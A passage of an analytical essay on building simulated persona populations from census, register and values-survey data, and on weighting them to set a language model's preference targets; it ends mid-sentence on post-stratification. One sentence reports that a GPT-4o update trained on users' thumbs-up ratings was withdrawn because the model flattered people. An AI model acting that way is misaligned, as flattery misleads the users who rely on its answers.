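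When a language model filled in details that the census leaves out, its own leanings entered the population. Li and colleagues simulated the 2024 US presidential election, using Llama 3.1 70B both to write the personas and to answer as them. Profiles with only the census traits came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of each profile, and when it wrote free-form biographies, every state voted Democratic. The personas with more invented detail also tended to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and a greener, more expensive car to a cheaper one. There were no real answers to compare with on those last questions, but the drift was in a consistent direction.

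Individual records, or microdata, make most of this invention unnecessary. The file behind the American assembly is the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) of the American Community Survey. It covers about 1% of the country's housing units and everyone who lives in them, and it records each person's age, income, marital status and occupation together, as the household reported them. The argument that census data cannot yield whole profiles therefore holds for published totals but not for microdata, at least for the traits the survey asks about.

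The U.S. Census Bureau alters some records to protect privacy. It exchanges some data between similar households in neighbouring areas, randomly changes some people's ages, and replaces extreme ages and incomes with averages, according to its *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2023)*. For example, a New Yorker who gave her age as 103 in 2017 would appear in the file as 95. These changes should have little effect on a national preference share.

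A population register, by contrast, is a running list of residents that officials update as people are born, move and die. South Korea publishes counts from its register every month, by sex, single year of age and place. No sample survey is as complete or as current. But the published counts cover only those variables, and people are counted at their registered address, which may not be where they live.

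### Personas that somebody else has made

Many researchers prefer to download a population rather than build one. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) offer 1,586 profiles based on the PUMS file, which they chose because ordinary census tables have little information on how traits combine. They list 33 attributes, including citizenship, disability, religion and political views. They drew personality scores from published probabilities and used GPT-4 to write the open-ended parts. The profiles include a 73-year-old Democrat from the Philippines who gardens and a ten-year-old Californian who likes to draw and is described as "Too young to have political views".

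GPT-4 also checked the profiles for consistency, and Castricato and colleagues discarded the roughly 8.5% that failed. Apart from mistakes and the changes the Bureau makes to hide people's identities, a real person's complete record cannot contradict itself. Either the failed profiles combined traits that did not come from the same person, or GPT-4 rejected real people whose lives looked unlikely. If it rejected real people, the filter removed the unusual combinations of traits that make microdata worth using.

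NVIDIA, the chip company, publishes much larger sets for several countries under the name Nemotron-Personas. The Korean set, released in April 2026, contains a million fictional adults aged 19 to 99. NVIDIA generated their traits with a statistical model based partly on official figures, then used a language model to write the descriptions.

In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) compared this set with official Korean sources. Age, sex and province matched closely, but the set over-represented people with bachelor's degrees by 7.1 percentage points and under-represented unmarried people by 9.3.

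The combinations of traits were worse. NVIDIA had warned in its documentation that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation "independently and interaction effects are not modelled". Bae measured the links between traits with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. Between field of study and occupation, V was 0.236 among real graduates but 0.080 among the personas, so a persona's degree had much less to do with its job than it should. The link between sex and occupation was also too weak, at 0.209 instead of 0.362, and women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times the official figure. Bae grants that the result for sex and occupation depends partly on how one classifies the personas' job titles. The military result is less doubtful. Korea conscripts its young men, and Bae uses a baseline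 of 26% to 29% in service, but the share among the personas stays flat at 1.1% to 1.7%.

### Who sat in the American assembly?

Mazeika and colleagues took seven traits from real census records and write that this "ensures that the simulated citizen assembly is demographically representative" of the United States. Whether this is true depends on how they sampled the records, which they don't explain.

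PUMS records stand for different numbers of people, so each has a person weight. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021) says users "must correctly apply weights". One reason is that the file overrepresents people in group quarters, the Bureau's term for places such as prisons, nursing homes and student halls. The 2023 file contains about 1% of households but about 2% of the people in group quarters, because the Bureau copied records from places it had sampled to fill in places it had not. A typical household record therefore stands for about 100 people and a typical group-quarters record for about 50. Roughly 2.5% of Americans live in group quarters, but they would make up 4.9% of the assembly if every record had the same chance of selection.

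The person weights also bring age, sex, race and Hispanic origin into line with the Bureau's published estimates, and a draw that ignored the weights would lose this correction. Drawing each record with a probability proportional to its weight preserves the correction. The resulting citizens should then count equally, because weighting them again would apply the correction twice.

Mazeika and colleagues don't mention a minimum age either. The file includes everyone in each household, including babies. About 22% of Americans are under 18, so without an age limit, 77% of the questions would have had at least one minor among their six citizens, and minors would have cast about 17,000 of the 76,476 votes. Each minor, even a toddler, would also have been assigned a political party.

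The researchers may also have set an age limit by accident. Their profiles included an occupation, which the file does not list for children under 16 or for adults who last worked more than five years ago. If the researchers used only complete records, they excluded those children and many retired people. The file also has no household income for people in group quarters, so requiring that field would have excluded prisoners and nursing-home residents.

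This kind of vagueness is also common with real participants. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which consults the public about AI, describes a panel of Americans as matching national census statistics, but nobody on it was under 18, so it can only match the adult population. Even among adults, older people were underrepresented. People aged 75 and over made up 4.1% of the panel, less than half their share of American adults.

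"Citizen" is also a loose term for the assembly's members, because the survey covers residents of any nationality, and about 7% of US residents are not citizens. PUMS records citizenship, and Castricato and colleagues included it in their profiles, but Mazeika and colleagues did not. A non-citizen in their assembly would have answered as an American with a party but no immigration status, possibly on questions about immigration. The assembly's profiles also omit education, which PUMS records.

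The survey samples households and group quarters, so the file has no records to draw for people who sleep outdoors or Americans who live abroad.

The Census Bureau doesn't ask about party, so Mazeika and colleagues used even odds, which reasonably reflect the two parties' relative size. KGUN 9, an Arizona television station, reports that 27% of the 13,454 adults in Gallup's 2025 survey called themselves Democrats and 27% Republicans. But 45% were independents, and the assembly had none. The share of independents was already 43% in 2023, the year of the census file, according to Semafor's *Record number of Americans identify as independents* (2026).

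In the researchers' defence, most independents lean towards a party. If leaners count as partisans, Democrats make up 47% of adults and Republicans 42%, and the assembly leaves out only the remaining tenth or so, who lean neither way. Counting leaners as partisans is reasonable if the two groups have much the same preferences. They may not, since Gallup found that 47% of independents called themselves moderate, compared with 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans.

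The coin toss caused larger errors in combinations of traits. As Mazeika and colleagues describe it, a citizen's party had no connection with race, age or state, so Wyoming and Vermont had the same party split. Suppose that 12% of partisans are Black and that 85% of Black partisans are Democrats, roughly as polls find. Black Republicans should then be 1.8% of partisans, but a coin toss makes them 6%, more than three times as many. The party labels are also wrong more often for the young than for the old, because more young people are independents. Semafor reports that 56% of Gen Z adults are independents, while Fox LA's *More Americans identify as political independents than ever, poll finds* reports a third or less among baby boomers and the generation before them.

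Assigning party by coin toss changes the target only if the effect of party on people's answers depends on their other traits. If being a Democrat and being Black each added a fixed amount to the chance of choosing $o_1$, the overall preference share would depend only on the totals for party and race, and the coin toss would do no harm. It would do harm if, for example, Black and white Republicans disagreed on a question on which Black and white Democrats agreed. A researcher with a good table of party by race, age and state could correct the proportions afterwards, because the coin toss produces some citizens of every combination, but this correction couldn't add the missing independents.

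The instructions about ideology changed the population again. If Llama followed the instruction against moderate Republicans, it left out the views of the fifth of Republicans who call themselves moderate. If the simulated Democrats otherwise resembled real ones, moderates would then make up 16% of the assembly, compared with about a third of American adults. The researchers give no reason for the instruction and don't compare the simulated answers with those of real Republicans. They may have noticed that Llama plays Republicans as too moderate and wanted to compensate, which would be a sensible aim.

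### One set of personas, several official populations

A well-made frame can still be out of date, or describe a slightly different population from the one a researcher has in mind. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measured how much this matters for the Korean Nemotron set. They sorted its million personas into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and compared each cell's share with official figures. They call the official shares a *reference distribution*. Every reference distribution has a source, a date and a definition of who belongs to the population.

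Their measure is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |q_c - p_c|$$

Here $p_c$ is the official share of cell $c$ and $q_c$ is its share among the personas. Suppose a country is 30% young, 40% middle-aged and 30% old, and the personas are 35%, 38% and 27%. The differences are 5, 2 and 3 points, so the distance is half their sum, or 5 points. The share of any group made up of whole cells is off by at most this distance. If the personas in each cell answered as the real people in it would, the wrong proportions would shift the share holding any preference by at most 5 points.

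Song and Hong compared the same personas with several official populations aged 19 and over:

| Reference distribution | Whom it counts | Distance from the personas, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Register, April 2026 | Korean nationals with a registered address, including those abroad | 1.81 |
| Register, January 2025 | The same | 0.75 |
| Register, October 2024 | The same | 0.83 |
| Census, November 2024, nationals | Korean nationals living in Korea | 0.56 |
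| Census, November 2024, everyone | Nationals and foreign residents living in Korea | 1.42 |
| Census, November 2025, nationals | Korean nationals living in Korea | 1.39 |

Song and Hong compare 1.81 points to the margin of error of a survey with about 2,900 respondents, and 0.56 points to that of a survey with about 30,000. Both figures are correct, so a seller of personas could quote 0.56 and a critic could quote 1.81.

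Much of the difference comes from the date. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register moved by 1.60 points, more than twice its distance from the personas at the start of that period. Korea is ageing quickly, and people aged 70 and over rose from 15.2% to 16.3% of the registered population aged 19 and over. At 15.2% of the personas, this group matches its share in the January 2025 register but appears underrepresented against the April 2026 one. A language model trained on these personas would keep the earlier age structure for as long as people used it.

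The definition of the population matters about as much. In autumn 2024 the register had about 1.25 million more Korean nationals aged 19 and over than the census did, because the register includes people studying or working abroad. But the census total also includes 1.93 million foreign residents.

The foreign residents make up 4.3% of the full census population and are absent from the count of nationals, yet the total variation distance between the two is only 1.31 points. This measure compares only the variables that define the cells, which do not include nationality, and foreign residents are similar enough to nationals in sex, age and province that much of their absence does not show. A set of personas could therefore leave out a whole minority and still come close to the official figures.

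Choosing a reference therefore partly means choosing whom to represent. Korean election pollsters weight to the register because it is the basis for the electorate. A developer who wants a model to reflect everyone living in Korea would need the full census, even though this set of personas is closer to the count of nationals. Reweighting can remove most or all of the difference on the variables it uses, but someone must first decide which population to match.

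Song and Hong want persona providers to disclose the source, date and population definition of their official statistics, and how they allocated people to combined cells. NVIDIA's documentation names Korea's statistical service but not the tables, dates or definitions. Song and Hong also advise users to repeat the comparison with current statistics, because a persona set that was accurate when built may no longer be accurate when they use it.

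### The missing teenagers

Correcting a population's proportions requires at least one respondent in each group. The Korean set has nobody under 19. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) shows what happens when a researcher uses the set for teenagers anyway.

Kim compared simulated answers from these personas with the Korea Media Panel Survey, which asks household members whether they use services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions. In the youngest group compared, ages 10 to 19, every simulated person was 19, but only 75 of the 484 survey respondents (15.5%) were.

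Kim took the answers of one model, EXAONE, and calculated how far its rates of use for this group were from the rates in the survey, averaged over six services and both sexes:

| Groups compared | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Simulated teenagers and real 19-year-olds | 7.45 |
| Simulated teenagers and everyone aged 10 to 19 | 11.84 |
| Simulated teenagers and those aged 18 and under | 12.89 |
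| Real 19-year-olds and those aged 18 and under | 11.79 |

The simulated teenagers came closest to real 19-year-olds, the people they actually described. Kim calls the error a mismatch of population definition rather than a failure of prediction. The last row supports this, since real 19-year-olds would also have been poor substitutes for younger teenagers. Because there were only 75 real 19-year-olds, the order of the gaps is more reliable than their exact size. Even for the right age, the model was far off, with a gap of 7.45 points.

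Weighting can't close this gap, because there are no simulated respondents aged 10 to 18 whose preferences could be weighted. A researcher can give the 19-year-olds the weight of all teenagers, and the age totals will then match the official ones. But 84.5% of that weight will represent people aged 10 to 18, whom the 19-year-olds don't resemble. If teenagers were 10% of the constituency, an error of 11.84 points among them would move the overall share by about 1.2 points, and comparing the weighted age groups with official totals wouldn't reveal it.

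Kim recommends changing the boundaries of the groups to fit the persona source, or leaving out any that can't be made to fit. When the target is used to set a model's values, leaving out a group changes whom the target represents, so a developer who leaves out children should say that it represents adults. A developer who wants to include children needs a sampling frame that contains them, such as PUMS, and then has to find out whether a language model can answer for a ten-year-old.

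### How often do researchers name the population?

Gaps like this are easy to find once someone has stated which population the personas are supposed to represent, but often nobody has. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models, published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 27 (43%) targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 8% targeted a population defined by geography, such as that of the United States. In 41 studies (65%), the main text did not explicitly discuss whether the personas were representative, and in 30 it mentioned no demographic attributes.

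Twenty-one of the studies reused an existing persona dataset without changing it, so they also left out anyone missing from the original.

Some of these studies didn't need a representative population. The largest group, 28 of the 63, was mainly about personalisation, which means adapting a system to an individual user, and varied personas may be enough to test that. The review also covers only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so it may have missed work by survey researchers, who tend to be more careful about sampling. But when the personas' combined answers become a model's training target, the proportions of different personas affect that target.

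Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting the target population, the attributes, the source of the data and the method of construction, and for sharing the complete dataset and code. Mazeika and colleagues do better on it than most, since they name the country, the census file, its year and the traits they used. In three more sentences, they could have reported whether they used the person weights, what minimum age they set, and whether non-citizens took part.

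## What would a sample of all humanity look like?

No agency keeps a list of everyone alive, so anyone extending Mazeika and colleagues' sample of the United States to all of humanity has to assemble a sampling frame from national sources. Ideally, the frame would give every living person a known chance of selection and keep each person's traits together, as the American census file does. Existing sources come close to this for some countries, but not for India or China, which together hold more than a third of the world's people.

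### How many people live where

National population totals usually come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which covers 237 countries or areas and breaks its estimates down by sex and single year of age. The estimates draw on 1,910 censuses, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development.

About 8.3 billion people were alive in July 2026, according to *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026) from JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. India had 1.48 billion of them (17.8%), China 1.41 billion (17.0%) and the United States 350 million (4.2%). Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria came next, with around 3% each. An assembly of six people drawn at random from all humanity would contain on average about one person from India and one from China, and on 77% of the questions it would contain no American.

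Official estimates of the world population differ by more people than most countries contain. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), the UN estimated that the population reached eight billion in November 2022. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives the year as 2023 and projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026. The difference hardly matters for weighting, since Americans make up 4.2% of the world population on either set of figures.

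Old census data is a bigger worry. IPUMS's *World Microdata Inventory* dates the last census in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which now has over 100 million people, to 1984 and lists none for Afghanistan or Eritrea. India held its last census in 2011. TRENDS MENA's *India set to overtake China as world's most populous country* reports that India postponed its 2021 census because of the coronavirus. The count was later scheduled for early 2027. India's weight, the largest in any population-based sample of the world, is therefore projected from figures 15 years old.

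### Records of whole people

A persona also needs an occupation, an education and a family that plausibly belong to one person. The largest public collection of individual records with these details is IPUMS International, run from the University of Minnesota. It holds more than a billion anonymised records from over 100 countries. Its staff harmonise them, so a given level of schooling has the same code in Kenya as in Mexico. Most of the census samples cover basic demographics, and many add religion, work, income or disability.

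IPUMS's *Sample characteristics* for China shows that the newest Chinese records come from the November 2000 census, so they include nobody born since then. About half of Chinese workers farmed in 2000, compared with under a quarter now, so a researcher who corrected only the ages could still simulate far too many farmers.

For India, IPUMS has employment surveys instead of a census, and the latest ended in June 2010. That survey left out homeless people, foreign nationals, hospital patients, prisoners awaiting trial, and anyone living in a barracks, an orphanage or an ashram.

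Smaller countries often have better census data available. *New Data! IPUMS International Spring 2025 Data Release* (Burk, Cleveland and colleagues, 2025) announced samples from Kenya's 2019 census and Mongolia's 2020 census. But the files arrive slowly. Of the recent censuses that IPUMS planned to release in 2026, only the Philippine one took place in 2020 or 2021, according to a staff reply in IPUMS's *2020 / 2021 Census round availability*.

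A researcher can still use this patchwork by first drawing a country, with a probability equal to its weight, and then drawing a person from the best file for that country. This at least keeps errors in the files separate from the choice of country weights, so a bad Chinese file will misdescribe China without changing its weight in the sample.

### Surveys of what people value

Census records contain almost nothing about people's values. The World Values Survey has asked about them since 1981, in interviews with over 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* by the Policy Institute at King's. Its seventh wave closed in April 2024 after late additions from India and Uzbekistan. The European Values Study, a sister survey, offers a file that combines both projects' results from 2017 onwards, with more than 156,000 respondents from 92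 countries or regions, an average of about 1,700 each.

Drawing respondents at random from the combined file therefore weights countries almost equally, even if the researcher doesn't intend it. A typical country supplies about 1% of the respondents, so India, with a typical sample, would have a share about one-sixteenth as large as its share of the world's population. Weighting can restore India's share, but 1,700 people spread over 28 states is about 60 per state, which is thin evidence about such a varied country.

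The eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run to the end of 2026. A year in, the World Values Survey (2025) was aiming for more than 80 countries and still looking for lead investigators, particularly in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Investigators have to raise the money for their own countries' fieldwork. The British team received a £1 million grant, while in January 2025 teams in Chile, Germany, Mexico and several other countries were still seeking funds. European fieldwork started only in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*.

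Whether a country is surveyed therefore depends partly on whether somebody can find a sponsor. The University of Michigan's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey* describes the survey as covering 90 countries, together home to more than 90% of the world's population. But no single wave has covered all the countries that have ever taken part, and the survey interviews only adults.

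### How much should each country count?

Suppose that three countries have 1,400 million, 340 million and 60 million people, and that 40%, 55% and 80% of them respectively prefer outcome $o_1$ to $o_2$. Nobody disputes these figures. The world's preference share still depends on how much each country counts:

| Rule | Weights of the three countries | Share for $o_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| By population | 77.8%, 18.9%, 3.3% | 44.2% |
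| By square root of population | 58.8%, 29.0%, 12.2% | 49.2% |
| By number of users | 41.2%, 50.0%, 8.8% | 51.0% |
| Second country alone | 0%, 100%, 0% | 55.0% |
| Equally | 33.3% each | 58.3% |

In the row for users, we assume that a tenth of the people in the first country and half of those in the other two use the model. A model trained on either of the first two rows would learn to prefer $o_2$, and one trained on any other row would learn to prefer $o_1$.

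Population weighting follows from treating people as equals, and it is the natural reading of Goodin's case for a worldwide electorate and of Yudkowsky's remark that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. India and China hold 35% of the weight, but they decide as blocs only if their people agree with one another, and in a preference share, Indians who disagree with most Indians count the same as everyone else. This weakens the usual complaint that population weighting lets a few giant countries decide. Small cultures have a better complaint, since a random sample of 20,000 people would contain about one Icelander.

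The UN General Assembly weights countries equally, giving each state one vote. Equal weighting suits agreements between governments, and researchers who compare cultures and have no reason to care more about the populous ones. It is hard to defend as a way to count people's preferences. With 237 countries and areas, each would have 0.42% of the total, so one inhabitant of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count as much as 150,000 Indians.

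Equal weighting also requires a list of countries, and existing lists differ. The UN General Assembly has 193 members, the UN's population tables have 237 entries, and the World Values Survey has sampled Puerto Rico separately from the United States. If the smallest country in the example split into two countries, each with the same level of support for $o_1$ as before, overall support for $o_1$ under equal weighting would rise from 58.3% to 63.8%.

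A developer that trains on its users' ratings weights countries by use, usually without deciding to. More precisely, it weights them by the number of ratings their users send, so heavy users count more than light ones. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, and soon withdrew the update because the model flattered people. The argument for weighting by use is the same as the argument for consulting users in general, that they depend on the product. Weighting by use also reinforces itself, because a model that suits its present users will attract more people like them, which gives that group more weight in the next round of training.

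The best-known compromise between weighting countries equally and weighting them by population is to weight each by the square root of its population. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, argued for this in 1946 for votes in a world assembly, and the Polish government wanted it for the Council of the European Union in 2007. The European Parliament uses a looser compromise, with 6 seats for Malta and 96 for Germany, which has about 150 times as many people.

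Penrose considered countries that vote as blocs. If a country's $N$ voters are as likely to choose one side as the other, the chance that a single voter decides the national result is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the country's delegate then casts a vote of weight $w$ in the assembly, the voter's influence there is roughly proportional to $w/\sqrt{N}$. For everybody to have equal influence, $w$ must be proportional to $\sqrt{N}$.

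Preference shares have no delegates. When 40% of a country chooses $o_1$, its contribution is 0.4 times its weight, and each person's influence is simply $w/N$. This is equal for everyone only when $w$ is proportional to $N$, so Penrose's own principle, applied to a simulated population, recommends weighting by population. The square root then becomes one of many possible compromises:

$$w_i = \frac{N_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j N_j^{\alpha}}$$

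Setting $\alpha$ to 1 weights countries by population, 0 weights them equally and 0.5 weights them by the square root of population. In the three-country example the majority changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.45, and it would be very hard to show that 0.5 is right and 0.4 is wrong. Square-root weights can also be manipulated by splitting a country. Dividing the smallest country in half raises support for $o_1$ from 49.2% to 50.7%, which reverses the result.

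A developer who wants to protect small cultures could sample them heavily, so that the simulation describes them well, and still weight the answers by population. Anything else these cultures need, such as control over their own language or land, seems more like a right than a reason to give their answers extra weight.

### Whom have projects with real people asked?

Several projects have asked real people how AI should behave, but none has sampled all of humanity. Collective Constitutional AI, run by Anthropic and CIP in 2023, recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the country on age, gender, income and geography. The participants proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Mazeika and colleagues' assembly represented the same constituency with simulated citizens.

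The PRISM project (2024), led by Hannah Rose Kirk, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, and they rated their own conversations with 21 language models. Only the British and American samples matched a census. The other participants made the sample more diverse but did not represent any country's population.

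Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) grew out of a study of 15,000 people, in representative samples from the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. The dataset has almost 200,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, made by annotators in the same five countries. About a quarter of humanity lives in those countries, but they don't include China or any African country.

Two other projects surveyed a wider range of people. In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment team published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. The team compared their judgments with OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules. In its Global Dialogues, CIP surveys about 1,000 people from dozens of countries at a time, with new topics each round.

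A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share of people worldwide who give a particular answer, with a margin of error of about 3 points. It would include 178 people from India, 170 from China and 42 from the United States, and the margin for the Americans alone would be about 15 points. But the five projects' samples weren't random. All five recruited online, so the roughly a quarter of humanity that doesn't use the internet couldn't be selected, and people who join paid research panels may differ from their neighbours in ways that censuses don't measure.

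A developer could still check its personas against the answers these projects collected before relying on simulation to represent the people the projects missed.

### Personas built from values

Most persona sets describe a person by nationality, age and occupation, and leave the language model to infer the person's values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) start from the values instead. They took individual respondents from the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into short written descriptions. The map places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

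A language model then answered 35 other questions from the survey in the role of each persona, on matters such as confidence in the police, whether divorce is justifiable, and rule by the army. The researchers averaged the answers over each country's personas to predict the national average, then compared the prediction with the real one.

They tried this with twelve models and ten countries. Nine, including Japan, Sweden, Ghana and Jordan, lie at the outer edge of the map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, value personas produced smaller errors than prompts that named only the country or gave a demographic profile. The gains were largest for countries that tend to be underrepresented in training data, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference. Much of the improvement appeared with relatively few personas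 per country.

This is good evidence that personas built from stated values reproduce a country's average answers better than demographic profiles do, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the values and the averages came from the same survey. It doesn't show that a persona can predict what a particular person would say. The evidence about humanity as a whole is weaker, because the ten countries have about 4% of the world's people and include neither India nor China. Abels and colleagues also caution that the method might work less well outside this survey.

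The simulated answers also varied much less than people's real ones. Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, spreads them out but drags the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore correct the probabilities $p_k$ of the possible answers $r_k$ with a second term:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \exp(\beta r_k)$$

The temperature $T$ controls the spread, and $\beta$ restores the original average. On the survey's longer scales, this adjustment brought the variety of answers much closer to the human level. It would have no effect on a forced choice between two outcomes, because if $o_1$ counts as 1 and $o_2$ as 0, the average is the preference share, and the adjustment keeps the average fixed.

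Value personas also require a world frame of people whose values have already been measured, which a census doesn't provide. The frame therefore covers only the adults and countries that a values survey has reached, and country weights still have to come from elsewhere. Abels and colleagues warn against using simulated answers in place of public consultation or in high-stakes decisions, and using them to set the preferences of a widely used model would seem to do both.

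### One persona for every person alive?

The largest attempt at a simulated world is Persona 8B, which Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) built in *MatrAIx* for testing chatbots, websites and apps. It has about 8.3 billion records, roughly one for each living human, but these don't correspond to particular people. The researchers generated about ten billion records, removed contradictions and duplicates, and then dropped another 1.35 billion to reach the size they wanted. Only about 2.2 million records, less than 0.03%, derive from information about real people.

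Each record can have up to 1,290 traits, from age and region to risk tolerance and a taste for knitting. For the synthetic records, a program draws the traits one at a time, and the traits it has already drawn alter the odds for the next:

$$p(v \mid \text{earlier traits}) \propto \pi(v)\, r(v)\, m(v)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the share of the whole population with value $v$, $r(v)$ raises or lowers that share based on the earlier traits, and $m(v)$ is 0 for impossible combinations and 1 for all others. In the paper's illustration, 15% of all people speak English at a native level, compared with 60% of those whose main language is English and 35% of North Americans. These are 4 times and 2.33 times the starting share, so $r$ is their product, 9.33, for someone who belongs to both groups. After the same calculation for the other levels of English, such a person has a 75% chance of speaking it at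 a native level.

The method improves on drawing traits separately, and it makes sense when no source reports all the traits together. But multiplying the two adjustments can count the same fact twice. North Americans are often native speakers of English largely because English is their main language. If living in North America made no further difference, the right answer would be about 61%, which is the 60% figure after excluding the impossible case of an English speaker with no English. The researchers can weaken each adjustment with an exponent, but they need data on the combination of traits to know by how much. There are 1,290 traits and nearly 7,000 links between them, so the researchers can check few such combinations.

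The public version is a file of just under a million personas:

| Origin of the records | Number | Share of file |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400,000 | 40.0% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 | 32.3% |
| Stack Overflow's survey of software developers | 113,120 | 11.3% |
| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 | 9.8% |
| General Social Survey (United States) | 63,532 | 6.4% |
| PRISM participants | 1,487 | 0.1% |
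| Volunteers | 355 | under 0.1% |

Li, Hao and colleagues knew that these sources don't represent the world, so they chose the synthetic personas to compensate. If the other records contained too few rural people, for instance, they picked more rural personas. They did this for age, region, gender and whether people live in towns or the countryside, and describe the result as a best-effort match on each of those four variables separately.

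That procedure doesn't correct for fame or occupation. Nearly a third of the personas come from people notable enough for a Wikipedia biography, and at least one in nine come from respondents to a survey of software developers, who are well under 1% of humanity. The procedure can only partly correct for region. American respondents to the General Social Survey alone make up a larger share of the file than the 4.2% of the world's population who live in the United States, so Americans would be overrepresented even if the researchers chose no synthetic Americans. The researchers publish the shortfalls with the data and say that a group of their personas is not a probability sample of any real population.

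They also tested whether models play the personas as described. In 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), the model showed or avoided a habit, such as using jargon or emoji, as the profile specified. This is evidence that a profile affects the model's manner, but it provides little evidence about whether a real person with that profile would make the same choices.

On one product page, the researchers gave identical groups of personas to three language models and counted how many personas chose a paid plan. The share ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%, depending on the model. That 71-point gap is five times the gap between the population-weighted and equally weighted results in the three-country example.

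## How do quotas, post-stratification and raking change the count?

A set of personas rarely has the same mix of people as the population it should represent. Researchers can correct for this by setting quotas before the personas answer, or by counting some answers more than others afterwards. Pollsters have long done both with real people, and the arithmetic is the same for simulated respondents.

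Imagine a set of 100 personas, each young or old and urban or rural. A model answers one question in the role of each persona, choosing between outcomes $o_1$ and $o_2$:

| Cell | Personas | Share choosing $o_1$ | Votes for $o_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young urban | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Young rural | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Old urban | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Old rural | 30 | 50% | 15 |

If every answer counts equally, the preference share for $o_1$ is 60%. But 50% of the personas are young and 60% live in cities, compared with 40% and 50% of the population in official figures. The set has too many young city dwellers, who support $o_1$ most strongly, so the 60% share for $o_1$ is probably too high.

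### Quotas fix the mix in advance

A quota is a fixed number of places for one kind of respondent. Suppose a census table shows that the population is 25% young urban, 15% young rural, 25% old urban and 35% old rural. A researcher fills 100 places in those proportions, and the personas in each cell divide as before. The share for $o_1$ is then 52%. Each persona stands for the same number of people, so the researcher can count them without weights.

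Statisticians have mixed views of quotas, because an interviewer who must find fifteen young rural people tends to take whoever is easiest to reach. Simulated quotas avoid this problem because a program can draw at random from all the records in a cell, though any faults in the records will still affect the sample. Organisers of real citizens' assemblies often fill their quotas by lottery for a similar reason.

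Quotas also reduce random variation in the result. If a researcher drew 100 people at random from a perfect frame, the number of young city dwellers would vary from draw to draw, and the share for $o_1$ would have a standard deviation of about 5.0 points. Quotas for the four cells reduce it to 4.4. In Mazeika and colleagues' assembly of six citizens per question, a quota of three Democrats and three Republicans would have ruled out single-party panels. Six places can't match the four cells here, since 15% of six is 0.9, but over ten questions a researcher could divide the 60 places exactly, into 15, 9, 15 and 21.

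Quotas are much weaker when the researcher knows only the total for each variable. Many different panels contain 40 young people and 50 city dwellers. If $a$ of the 100 are both young and urban, the other cells must hold $40-a$, $50-a$ and $10+a$ people, and the percentage choosing $o_1$ is

$$0.9a + 0.3(40-a) + 0.3(50-a) + 0.5(10+a) = 32 + 0.8a$$

Since $a$ can range from 0 to 40, panels that meet both quotas can produce any share from 32% to 64%. A researcher who draws each persona's age and place separately will get an $a$ of about 20 and a share of about 48%.

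### Why cheap personas still need weights

Generating another persona costs almost nothing, so researchers could produce the right mix every time. This is the easiest solution where the sampling frame allows it.

Some persona sets can't grow, such as those built from World Values Survey respondents, which can describe only people the survey interviewed. Answers can also be harder to replace than personas. A developer with a million answers from last year could collect new ones for this year's population, but if the model that plays the personas has changed, the new answers will reflect both the new population and the new model. Reweighting the old answers changes only the composition of the population.

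A developer might also change the constituency, for example by counting foreign residents or by weighting countries by population instead of equally. If the personas already include everyone who now counts, the developer can reweight their existing answers without collecting new ones.

Researchers also unbalance samples on purpose. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, explain that survey designers may give a group of special interest a higher chance of selection. They then start from a base weight,

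$$d_k = \frac{1}{\pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of selecting respondent $k$. Someone with one chance in 100 of selection stands for 100 people. Such weights let a researcher sample a small country like Iceland heavily and still count it at its true size.

Quotas and weights can also be combined. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a panel whose designers drew personas by demographic group, had a model answer for each one, and then calibrated the results to estimates from a real survey.

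### Post-stratification corrects each cell

Post-stratification divides each cell's share of the population by its share of the sample. In general form, the weight of respondent $k$ in cell $g$ is

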